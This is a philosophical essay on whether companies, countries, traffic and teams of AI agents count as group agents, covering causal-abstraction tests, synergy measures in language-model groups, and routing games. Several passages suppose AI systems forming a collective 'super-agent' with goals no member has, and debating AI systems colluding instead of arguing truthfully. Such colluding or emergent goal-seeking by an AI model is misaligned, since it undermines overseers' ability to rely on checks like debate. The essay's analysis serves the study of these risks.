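This account works less well for a whole company. A warehouse worker may load returned kettles without knowing that there is a recall, and a company may honor a ten-year lease after everyone who negotiated it has left. Kirk Ludwig, another American philosopher, extends the individualist approach to such cases. He begins with the meaning of sentences about what "we" did. For "we moved the piano" to be true, each of us must have been an agent of the same moving of the piano, but the group doesn't have to be an agent as well. For institutions, he adds roles. When the finance director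 signs the lease, her signature counts as the company's because people accept that whoever holds her position can bind the company. Her successor inherits the position, and the lease stays in force. On Ludwig's account, individuals, their roles and the rules they accept are enough to make "the company signed a lease" true.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that interlocking personal intentions leave out what people owe each other when they act together. If two people are walking together and one turns for home without a word, the other is entitled to object. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which the walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. People jointly committed to doing something "as a body" form what she calls a plural subject. They can also be jointly committed to a belief. If the board has found the kettles defective and Costa, speaking as a director, tells a reporter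 that they are fine, Adler can rebuke her even if he knows she believes it. Gilbert can therefore say that a group believes something its members do not, without giving the group a separate mind.

A realist can accept much of this as an account of how a company works from the inside. List himself says that joint action may be an ingredient in group agency. But the realist needs some pattern that we miss if we look only at the members. Suppose the ferry company matches a rival's fare cut. The interlocking intentions of its managers explain why these managers cut the fares, but not why almost any other managers would have done so too. An individualist can add that anyone in those posts would face the same sales targets and bonuses. The two sides then disagree about whether targets that stay with the posts when the people change explain the fare cut without the company having goals, or amount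 to the company having goals. Ludwig's account of roles makes the first view possible, but a functionalist has good reason to hold the second.

### Whether a useful model shows that its object exists

Someone might need to attribute "beliefs" to a company to predict its behavior and still deny that those beliefs are real. Moen notes that scholars of international relations commonly model one country's "desire" to cut military spending as depending on its "beliefs" about whether another country will do the same. Yet they usually don't think that a country or its government is actually an agent. List cites models of this kind as evidence that group agents are real. If the people who build the models regard the agency as a simplification, it is less clear that their theories commit us to the existence of group agents.

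Physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces without concluding that such surfaces exist. They know the model leaves out friction, and their predictions improve when they include it. We can apply a similar test to companies by checking whether facts about their members improve our predictions. They do in Bose's case, because his preferences explain a finding that the evidence made unlikely. They may help very little in the case of the fare cut.

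*Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (Pettit 2014) rejects three ways of treating group agents as fictions. The first, which Quinton held, treats them as expressive fictions, so that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor for its members' beliefs. Pettit accepts this for the bond market and the electorate, but not for groups with the right organization.

Those who regard group agency as a pragmatic fiction think the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for the group. Pettit finds this view in Thomas Hobbes, who said that when an assembly represents a group, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Pettit replies that a majority can contradict itself, so a group that wants to speak coherently can't just follow the majority. Moen accepts the point about majorities but thinks individuals still control what the group says, by setting the agenda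 and voting tactically.

The third view is that a group agent is a theoretical fiction, which helps us model the social world but would not be needed in a complete theory of it. Pettit rejects this view by relying on Dennett's claim that any system we can reliably interpret as an agent is an agent. As Moen notes, List is more cautious and takes successful interpretation only as a good indication of agency. The argument from explanation therefore proves more on Pettit's view, where the skeptic has no further fact to deny once the intentional stance works well enough, than on List's, where something we discover inside the group could still outweigh that success. A skeptic who thinks that only conscious beings can be agents will reject both views, unless companies turn out to be conscious.

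### Hunters, chimpanzees and a five-billion-dollar fine

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that the scientific study of human cooperation does not need group agents. She relies on the work of Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who compares young children with chimpanzees. He holds that when wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys, each wants the prey for itself, and they coordinate their positions without sharing a goal. After the catch, each tries to grab the meat, and the dominant animal usually gets the most. In comparable experiments, human infants can cooperate toward a common goal.

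Tomasello proposes that this ability evolved in two steps. Early humans had to hunt together or starve, so partners learned to form a joint goal and divide the roles. About 150,000 years ago, groups became too large for all members to know each other, and people began to coordinate through conventions that each member could expect the others to know. Tomasello sometimes writes of a "we" or a "plural agent", but Spiegel reads these terms as shorthand for new capacities in individuals.

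She then argues that List and Pettit's reasons for believing in group agents show only that it is practical to talk about them. Physicists use the laws of thermodynamics because it is easier than tracking every particle, although those laws reduce to statistical mechanics. Spiegel sees no reason in principle why research, with help from AI, could not describe more and more collective behavior in terms of individuals. She also asks why inconsistent majorities should lead us to credit the board with a mind that resolves them. We could instead say that the directors have failed to form a collective view, or relax the conditions on the voting rule until it gives a result they can accept.

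Spiegel's comparison with thermodynamics supports realism more than her own view. The temperature of a gas reduces to the motion of its molecules, and the gas really does have a temperature. If companies reduce to people in the same way, it doesn't follow that they are fictions. Spiegel answers that a new level of description doesn't bring a new level of existence. She treats the human mind differently because she thinks we have separate indications that mental phenomena exist. But her answer is a philosophical objection to inferring existence from explanation, and Tomasello's findings don't establish it. They concern how people became able to cooperate, and the research wasn't designed to test whether we can predict what a modern company does from facts about its staff.

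Spiegel finally argues against the view that we need group agents to assign responsibility. A US regulator fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy collected data on some 87 million users without their consent. Spiegel points out that an employee who knew nothing about the violations may lose her job because of such a fine, since sanctions always reach individuals in the end. She would prefer transparent structures in which particular people have duties and face penalties for neglecting them. This is a serious objection to corporate fines, but it doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong. Punishing a wrongdoer can also harm people who did nothing wrong, as when a father's speeding fine leaves his children poorer.

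### What "the company is misaligned" then means

Suppose that after Bose's false vote, the kettle company keeps selling kettles with loose handles, and a regulator says the company is misaligned with safety law.

A realist can take this literally, as a claim about the company's own attitudes. Perhaps it puts sales ahead of safety, or falsely believes that its kettles are sound. Such a claim needs evidence that the attitudes led to the sales. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, make a parallel point about blame. They imagine that a mole planted in the oil company BP by a foreign official caused an oil spill, and that BP's policies had nothing to do with it. BP would not be responsible for the spill, even if it were the kind of thing that can be responsible. A bad goal isn't enough either, since someone who sets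 out to rob a store but finds that another thief got there first did not commit the robbery.

For an eliminativist, the regulator's sentence is shorthand for the fact that Bose lied about the defect, Costa made an honest mistake, and the board's procedure let one false vote decide the matter. In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2023) argues that members are responsible for what their group does because they control what it comes to believe. But the shorthand has to cover incentives and procedures as well as people, because if the regulator only has Bose removed, the next director may face the same temptation.

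On the fictionalist reading, the regulator is using a model. She treats the company as if it wanted to save money and predicts it will recall the kettles once the expected fine exceeds the cost of a recall. "Misaligned" then means the goal in her model conflicts with the law. She can use the model as long as it predicts well, and look at the directors when it doesn't.

The regulator can order the company to stop selling the kettles without choosing among these readings, because the sales break the law on any of them. The choice matters more when she asks how to prevent it from happening again. The same question arises for a team of AI agents that produces unethical business proposals. Bhargava and Velasquez contrast AI agents with corporations because an AI agent is not made up of other agents, but this contrast does not hold for a team of AI agents. If "the team is misaligned" is shorthand,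 the team's developers should look for the fault in the models, their instructions and the way the team combines their work. If it is literally true, the developers also need to test the team as a whole, since it may have a goal that none of the models has.

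## Measuring how far a group acts as one agent

The intentional stance gives developers only a rough way to check whether a team of AI agents has a goal of its own, because the stance is so easy to adopt. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn it into a mathematical test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They compare a detailed model of the members with a simple model that contains a single agent, and check whether the simple model still predicts the group's behavior after someone changes the circumstances. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has alone.

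In the ferry example, we can predict how the company's fares would change after its rival's fare cut in two ways. We can work out how each manager would respond and what fares would result once those responses settle, or we can calculate the best fares for a single agent that owns all the company's ships and knows about the cut. If the two calculations agree for this change and for every other change we care about, such as a fuel tax or a strike at Zeebrugge, the company counts as a collective agent. Agreement about today's fares alone would prove little, because a company whose fares a regulator fixed years ago might happen to charge what a single profit-seeking owner would.

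### From many players to one

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the members with a causal game, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It contains decisions by the players, chance events and utilities (numbers that measure how well things turn out for a player). Each of these variables also has a mechanism, the rule that generates its value. The mechanism of a decision is the player's policy.

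Their main standard of rationality is the best response. Let *c* stand for all the other mechanisms in the game, including the other players' policies, and let U be a player's utility. A policy *s* is a best response to *c* when no alternative has a higher expected utility:

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every available policy s′.

A player is an agent with utility U if her policy is a best response in every possible context *c*, not only the actual one. Whether she is an agent therefore depends on how her policy would change if her situation did. A game is in a Nash equilibrium when every player's policy is a best response to all the others, and some games have several equilibria.

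The one-agent model is a second, smaller diagram, and two translations connect it to the game. The first, τ, turns detailed outcomes into coarse ones, for instance dozens of managers' decisions into one list of fares. The second, ω, turns a change among the members or their surroundings into a change in the one-agent model. The small model is an abstraction of the large one if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

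P[game after y](τ(V)) = P[one-agent model after ω(y)](V*).

Here V stands for the variables of the game and V* for those of the one-agent model. The equation requires the same probabilities whether we change the game and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then make the change. If there are several equilibria, the possible results on both sides must match. In a strong abstraction, every change we can make to the one-agent model also has a counterpart in the game.

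### An actor and a critic

Some AI systems that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get the highest prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither has the reward as its utility, but the pair as a whole seems to pursue it.

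Suppose the actor can pull a left or a right lever. The left lever puts a machine in its good state 20% of the time, and the right lever does so 70% of the time. The good state yields a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10% of the time. The critic's most accurate predicted chance of reward is 0.26 for the left lever (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 0.66 for the right, so the actor pulls the right lever. Swapping the two reward rates changes the predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices are the same for every setting of these probabilities in a one-step problem of this kind.

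The abstraction solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world, although the system they form clearly does. The abstraction provides an argument that a one-agent diagram can also describe the pair, a possibility that Zachary Kenton and colleagues raised in 2023 without arguing for it.

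The one-agent model matches the group's behavior when the levers or rewards change, but not when someone tampers with the critic. If someone rigs the critic to always predict 0.9 for the left lever, the actor will pull left even when the right lever pays better, and the one-agent model will predict the wrong choice. A group can therefore act as one agent under some changes and not under others. This distinction also applies to Moen's case of the director who votes against his own belief. A one-agent model of the kettle company might predict its response to new evidence or a higher fine, but fail when Bose acquires a private reason to lie.

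### Shared goals and fixed rules

Members with identical goals do not automatically form a collective agent, as a counterexample from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. In an adapted version, two departments of the kettle company each choose between an old and a new ordering system, and both care only about the company's output. Output is 2 if both use the new system, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. Once both use the old system, neither can raise output by switching alone, so they may both keep it. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new system. The game has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the abstraction fails.

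The group succeeds if each department chooses assuming that the other will adapt, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Giving every member of an AI team the same goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the team will act as one agent, because that also depends on how the members reason about one another.

Their Proposition 16, by contrast, rules out collective agency in some groups. It covers groups whose parts all have "independent mechanisms", meaning that each part keeps its policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Such a group cannot be a non-trivial agent, which by definition changes its policy between at least two situations. For example, a row of traffic lights on fixed timers may seem to cooperate to keep cars moving, but every timer keeps its schedule even if the road closes or the traffic doubles.

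The proof starts from any two situations that the supposed group agent might face. If the abstraction is strong, each situation corresponds to some change in the surroundings of the parts. The parts keep their policies under both changes, so the group's policy is the same in both situations. The proof also requires the one-agent model to preserve every distinction among the inputs to the group's decision. For example, if the lights treat buses and cars differently but the coarse model records only "vehicles", then when more buses come, the lights will seem to have changed their policy toward vehicles even though no light's policy has changed.

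A fixed policy can still produce varying behavior. A thermostat turns the heating on and off as the temperature changes, but its rule, to switch on below 20 degrees, would stay the same if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. It therefore does not qualify as a non-trivial agent in this sense, although List allows that it might be an agent in a very basic sense. A language model is harder to classify. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, so we could describe it as one unchanging rule for turning text into text. But if we add to its prompt that the heater now cools the room, a model controlling the heater may well leave it off when the room is cold. We could call that a new policy or an old policy with a new input, depending on how we draw the diagram.

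Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help with debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue against each other. Debate depends on real competition between the systems, and its safety guarantees could fail if they formed a collective agent with some aim other than arguing truthfully. The paper only sketches this use and doesn't test any language models.

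### Two countries and their pollution

The worked application in the paper concerns countries that choose how much to pollute. If country *c* emits q and the world emits Q in total, its utility is

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q².

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes each further unit less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the world's total. To find the best response, we set the derivative with respect to q to zero, which gives A − 2B·q − 2D·Q = 0, or

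q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Adding up this equation for all countries gives the total in equilibrium:

Q = ½·Σ(A/B) / (1 + Σ(D/B)).

If two countries each have A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5, their total emissions are ½ × 8 / (1 + 1) = 2, and each country emits 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the first country then taxes pollution, which cuts its A/B to 3, the total falls to ½ × 7 / 2 = 1.75. The first country emits 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625, and the second emits 2 − 0.875 = 1.125.

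The second country pollutes more even though its preferences have not changed. Because the world's total has fallen, an extra unit of pollution now does less harm, and the country takes advantage of this, as an agent would. Its response cancels a third of the first country's cut. If a treaty had kept the second country's emissions at exactly 1, the first country would have settled at about 0.67. Before the tax, we could not have told the free country from the bound one, since both would have emitted 1.

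### Five countries and a thousand voters

Countries don't have single utilities like this, so Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each with her own version of the formula. Citizens vote on their own country's pollution. The researchers lower the citizens' enthusiasm for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and compute the equilibrium among all the voters. They then check whether a model with only five agents, one per country, predicts the results. A neural network learns the translation ω, which maps the changes in the citizens to a new A/B for each country. The network is trained on 1,000 sets of changes and tested on 500 others.

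They try three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level with the highest total utility, and payments give everyone a reason to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and follows her preferences. The baseline is a constant prediction that ignores the changes.

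| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the constant prediction | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The scores in the last column, 95% for a VCG country and 89% for a median-voting country, are not a scale of agency, because they also depend on how well the network learned. A VCG country acts exactly as one agent would, since the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, with an A that is the sum of the citizens' own values, and so on for B and D. A perfect measure would therefore give it 100%. The missing 5% reflects what the network failed to learn, and some of the median-voting error may have the same cause.

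A good fit may prove little. The best-response equation can be rearranged as A/B = 2(q + (D/B)·Q), so whatever amounts the countries emit, we can find values of A/B that reproduce them exactly. Suppose we wrongly assume D/B = 0.5 for the country that the treaty binds to emit 1. After its neighbor's tax, we can still fit its behavior perfectly by supposing that its own A/B has fallen from 4 to about 3.67. Jørgensen and colleagues partly guard against this by first estimating each country's D/B from how its pollution changes with the world's total while its own citizens are left unchanged. This would reveal that the bound country ignores the total. But their network receives the changes to all 1,000 citizens, so it can fit whatever this estimate leaves unexplained as a shift in a country's wishes.

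A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. It would also use a stronger baseline than a constant prediction, such as a network that predicts pollution directly and contains no agents. If the five-agent model needed less data than that network, or predicted better under unfamiliar changes, that would be better evidence that its success came from treating the countries as agents. The published scores support the weaker claim that the five-agent model is useful. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

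A country ruled by a random dictator may still be an agent, despite the model's failure in this case. Once a citizen has been picked by lot, the country does exactly what maximizes her utility, which has the form that the model assumes. But the model has no information about which citizen was picked. The citizens' benefit from polluting ranges from 0.35 to 0.65 before any intervention, and the interventions lower it by at most 0.1, so who becomes dictator matters more than the interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a difficulty in learning ω for this rule. They also had to use an average value for D/B here, because their usual way of estimating it would have been biased.

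The random dictatorship has no goal that lasts after a new dictator is drawn. It is an agent each time it decides, but we can't predict today what it will want tomorrow, so it would be a poor partner for a ten-year lease. Pettit's standard requires a group agent to make commitments and honor them, and the random dictatorship would probably not meet it.

### Anything maximizes something

Any definition of an agent as something that maximizes a utility faces a triviality problem. If the utility is constant, everything counts as an agent, because no alternative could do better. A rock lying in a field, for example, maximizes a utility that is 7 whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues concede this, but reply that such a model avoids false predictions only because it makes no real ones. They therefore add the notion of a non-trivial agent, whose policy has to change with its situation.

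That addition excludes the rock and the traffic lights but still admits some odd cases. Suppose a law makes the second country emit whatever the first one emits, and nobody there weighs costs or benefits. Its behavior is the best response for an agent with the utility −q² + ½Q². Setting the derivative to zero gives −2q₂ + (q₁ + q₂) = 0, so q₂ = q₁. The copying country therefore counts as a non-trivial agent that dislikes its own pollution and enjoys the world's. We reject that description because the goal is bizarre and we know about the law, but neither reason is part of the test.

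Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test of agency needs outside help of this sort. In their view, whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They start from the conditions that an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions can depend on the observer's choices.

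For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of her or part of her surroundings depending on what she is doing. In the AI consultancy, we could include or exclude the program that delivers the agents' emails. For the origin of an action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and note that where an action originates in a causal model can depend on the choice of variables. For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and we could say that this is its goal. They also cite a result about inferring goals from behavior, which is that any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. For adaptation, as with the language model and its prompt, an observer must decide whether a new output counts as adapting or only a new policy does.

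Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. They also call the choices behind a frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and they agree about which objects will collide. Nobody has comparable rules for agency yet, but we can still defend a frame by showing that it predicts well, a criterion that Abel and colleagues suggest developing. Once we have fixed the frame, we can't also choose whether the system is an agent.

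People may disagree about whether a team of AI agents is itself an agent only because they draw its boundary differently. This choice can also affect whether they judge the team to be aligned. *a phylogeny of agents* considers a fully automated firm that we could describe as a market, a system that predicts its inputs, or a utility maximizer. It argues that the firm can be aligned and misaligned at once, depending on the type of agency we ascribe to it.

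### Agents made of agents

Suppose the simulated countries join blocs, and the blocs also bargain with one another. A theory of group agency should be able to treat the citizen, the country and the bloc as agents at the same time. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems and sets out three demands on one:

- The objects at every level must be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
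- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- The objects must represent intentionality, such as goals and beliefs.

A cult shows why the second demand is hard to meet. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says cult members have lost some of their agency to the group. They approve of what they do, and their goals match the cult's, so describing them in terms of utilities reveals no problem. He contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, whose members become more capable by belonging. He also wants a theory that can express goals about a group's own parts, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

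Kulveit finds that existing theories fall short. Social choice theory, which studies voting rules and includes the theorem about the kettle company's board, covers how members influence the group but not how the group influences them. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, don't include goals. Models of markets do better because traders and the market affect each other, but trading is too narrow a form of interaction. Kulveit hopes to build a theory on active inference, an approach from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, but he doesn't claim to have succeeded.

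The causal test partly meets these demands. It treats both citizens and countries as agents with utilities, and we could repeat the step for blocs of countries. It represents goals directly, though beliefs play little part in it. It does worst on relations between levels. Once five countries have replaced 1,000 citizens, the citizens no longer appear in the simplified model, so the model can't represent a country's desire for its citizens to be more patriotic. A cult might score very well on the test, because obedient members make a group easy to predict from a single goal. A high degree of group agency is therefore not necessarily good for the members or for anyone else.

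### Information that only the group carries

The causal test has so far rarely been applied to real AI agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports experiments on groups of language models, but it measured something else. In each group, ten agents tried to name whole numbers that would add up to a hidden target. They could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

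The agents do badly if they all think alike. If the target is 303 and all ten name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so it can't be 303. They succeed if, say, seven settle on 30 and three on 31. The game therefore rewards agents for taking on different roles without being told to.

Riedl's measure looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights only if the coins match. Either coin alone tells us nothing about the lamp, while both together tell us everything. If the two people instead read the same thermometer, their reports are redundant. Partial information decomposition, the mathematics behind the measure, divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

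I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

One of Riedl's tests applies this idea over time. Let Vₜ be the group's error in round *t*, and Xₖ,ₜ the amount by which agent *k* overshoots or undershoots an equal share of the target. The test computes

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

A positive result means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the sum of the members' separate contributions does. The test can miss synergy in a group whose members duplicate one another, because the formula then subtracts the same information many times.

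Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received an invented personality, and in the third, they received both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. The evidence comes from pooling many groups, since on one test only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce.

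The instruction to think about others made a clearer difference. The joint behavior of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. But overall success rates did not differ significantly among the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. Three of the four other models Riedl tried gave broadly similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop repeatedly overshooting and undershooting.

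A system can have either synergy or collective agency without the other. The coins and the lamp have synergy but no goal, and Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems. Ten identical agents that carry out the same plan in step might pass the causal test as one agent and yet show no synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) state more generally, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can provide only redundant information.

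Researchers haven't settled on a formula for synergy either. Riedl and Rosas note that there are several proposed ways to calculate redundancy, that some of the requirements behind them are incompatible, and that users must choose one to suit their data and problem. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so Riedl worked partly with pairs and triples of agents. Abel and colleagues' point about frames therefore applies to this measure too, although its inputs are just numbers from a game.

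Riedl's measure also takes the goal as given, because it calculates the group's error from the target number. To test whether ten agents pursue a goal as one, a researcher could change the target halfway through a game or tell half the agents to aim slightly above it. The researcher could then compare the group's next totals with those of a single player who controls all ten guesses.

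## Optimization with no agent behind it

Unlike ten language models guessing numbers, commuters choosing between two roads have no shared target, since each only wants to get to work. Yet their combined choices minimize a certain quantity exactly as a single planner trying to minimize it would. This makes traffic a hard case for any test that identifies agents by their behavior.

### An hour on the narrow road

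The English economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, and *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses it to introduce the mathematics of selfish routing. Every morning many drivers go from a suburb to the city by one of two roads. The wide road takes an hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them do and an hour if they all do.

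The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and anyone on the wide road gains by switching unless everyone else has already switched. So all the drivers take the narrow road and spend an hour. If they split evenly, half would spend an hour and half 30 minutes, for an average of 45.

The average time in hours is x·x + (1 − x)·1, or x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is one half. The drivers minimize something else:

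Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x).

| Share on the narrow road | Average time | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| ½ | 45 minutes | 0.625 |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 0.5 |

As drivers move from the even split to the narrow road, the average journey gets longer while Φ keeps falling. A driver who switches to the narrow road changes her own time by x − 1, and Φ changes at the same rate, so it adds up only the time drivers save for themselves. The average time changes at the rate 2x − 1 because it also includes the delay each switching driver causes to everyone already on the narrow road.

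Φ is the average journey time the drivers would calculate if they chose their roads one after another and each counted only those who had chosen before her. But nobody experiences those times, and no driver cares about their average. The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that a quantity like Φ, which game theorists call a potential function, exists for every game in which a player's costs depend only on how many others use the same roads, cables or other resources.

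The gap between what the drivers do and what would be best for them can be much larger. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, it has almost no delay until nearly everyone uses it. Under the best arrangement, about 79% of drivers take that road and the average journey is about 17 minutes. Left to themselves, all the drivers take it and spend an hour, as before.

### Would a behavioral test call the traffic an agent?

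Suppose roadworks slow the narrow road so that it takes 2x hours. Half the drivers then go back to the wide road, at which point both roads take an hour. The new Φ is x² + (1 − x), which is also smallest at x = 1/2. Traffic still settles where Φ is smallest after any other change to the roads, so a model with one agent that minimizes Φ predicts the traffic perfectly. The traffic passes the causal-abstraction test for every such change, and it even counts as a non-trivial agent.

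A more natural goal, such as short journeys, would not fit the traffic's behavior. The mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network that shows this. Two routes lead to a city, and each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. The drivers split evenly between the routes, and each journey takes 90 minutes. The council then builds a link between the midpoints of the routes, which takes no time to cross. Drivers can now take both x stretches and avoid both hour-long ones. When they all do so, each journey takes two hours.

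A planner who controlled every car would ignore the link and keep journeys at 90 minutes, because a new option can't hurt someone who is free not to use it. So the test correctly rules out an agent that wants short journeys. But it doesn't rule out an agent that wants a low Φ, because Φ for this network falls from 1.25 to 1 when the link opens.

Someone who defines agency by behavior can accept that result. If a thermostat might be an agent in a very basic sense, a system that adjusts to any road closure has at least as good a claim to be one. The one-agent model is also useful because, as Roughgarden points out, a potential function lets us study a game's outcome with standard optimization techniques. For a city with thousands of roads, this is much easier than following every driver. Φ may be a strange goal, but that is not an objection in itself, since people and companies have strange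 goals too.

The best reply uses List's requirement that the intentional stance tell us more than a mechanical account does. Here the mechanical account is that each driver takes the quickest road. We need that account to work out Φ, and it also covers cases in which Φ does not exist. Roughgarden gives an example with two players, which we can think of as haulage firms that each send a whole convoy along one route, with one convoy twice the size of the other. On his network, whichever routes the firms pick, one of them would do better to change. If they take turns, they repeat the same four moves forever. No quantity falls with every move, so there is nothing for a single agent to be minimizing, but the rule that each firm takes its quickest route still predicts every move.

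We can explain the traffic with a single rule, but explaining the ferry company through its managers takes facts about dozens of them. An eliminativist might still say that the company is no more an agent than the traffic is, because each manager does what her job rewards. I think the difference in how much we need to know is the right way to decide the case, but using it means giving up a purely behavioral test. On that test, the traffic does better than most companies because its behavior more closely fits that of a single agent. So does a soap film, which minimizes its area and re-forms when someone bends the wire frame.

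### Rational buyers, irrational total

Many markets would fail even the behavioral test, although they look like a similar case. In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the total demand of many rational consumers can follow almost any pattern. If there are enough consumers, total demand has to satisfy little more than two conditions: it depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people buy equals the value of what they sell.

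A village with a farmer and a weaver shows what can go wrong. The farmer has 35 sacks of grain to sell or keep and always wants three sacks for every bolt of cloth. The weaver has 35 bolts and always wants three bolts for every sack.

| Prices | Farmer wants | Weaver wants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sack $2, bolt $1 | 30 sacks, 10 bolts | 7 sacks, 21 bolts | 37 sacks, 31 bolts |
| Sack $1, bolt $2 | 21 sacks, 7 bolts | 10 sacks, 30 bolts | 31 sacks, 37 bolts |

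In both cases the pair has $105 between them. At the first prices they could afford the second basket, which would cost $99, but they ask for the first. At the second prices the first basket would cost $99, but they ask for the second. A single consumer who did this would prefer each basket to the other. The farmer and the weaver are each consistent, and the inconsistency in their combined choices comes from income. When grain is expensive the farmer is rich, and he spends most of his money on grain.

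The village also shows that a market doesn't always move toward the price that clears it. If a sack of grain and a bolt of cloth cost the same, the two households want exactly the 35 of each that exist. But if grain becomes slightly more expensive than cloth, they want more grain than exists, sellers raise the price further, and the shortage continues.

The theorem shows what is possible, not how often it happens. If all consumers had the same tastes and spent each extra dollar in the same way, the distribution of income wouldn't affect their total demand, which would look like one person's. Real consumers differ, so we have no general reason to expect "the market" to have consistent preferences. When a commentator says what the market wants, there may be no single set of preferences that fits both what it did last month and what it does today.

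### Four tests that look inside

The traffic fits a single goal but is not an agent, so we need other tests for agency. Four seem plausible, and we can use the kettle company to illustrate what each requires.

The first is whether **a shared representation guides action**. Once the board has found the kettles defective, that finding guides the staff, including those who disagree with it, even if it is false. Drivers may all look at the same traffic map, but each uses it for her own journey. The queue on the narrow road influences every driver, but it doesn't represent how long the road takes. It therefore can't be wrong about that, as a forecast can be while still guiding the company that made it.

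The second is whether the system **repairs its inconsistencies**. The kettle company's board does this when it has a feedback stage. On the morning after Braess's link opens, every driver loses half an hour, although all the old routes are still there. Each driver may notice the delay, but no mechanism compares the two mornings and restores the better pattern.

The traffic passes the third test, **new routes when blocked**, because drivers take another road when one is closed. A stream that meets a fallen tree would pass too, so the test is more informative if we block the supposed goal instead of the road. Suppose the council charges drivers on the narrow road a toll that they value at half an hour. Half of them move to the wide road, the average journey falls to 45 minutes, and the old Φ rises from 0.5 to 0.625. An agent that wanted a low Φ would have looked for a way around the toll, as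 a company with a profit target looks for loopholes in a new tax. The traffic instead settles at the minimum of a new potential that includes the toll. Some drivers may campaign against the toll, but they will do so to save money rather than to lower Φ.

The last test is whether the whole can **respond to reasons addressed to it**. If a newspaper proves that an even split would save 15 minutes on average, every driver can accept the proof and still take the narrow road, because it is never slower for her. The proof shows what the drivers should do together, but nobody can respond on behalf of them all. By contrast, a regulator who writes to the kettle company gets an answer that the company must then stand by.

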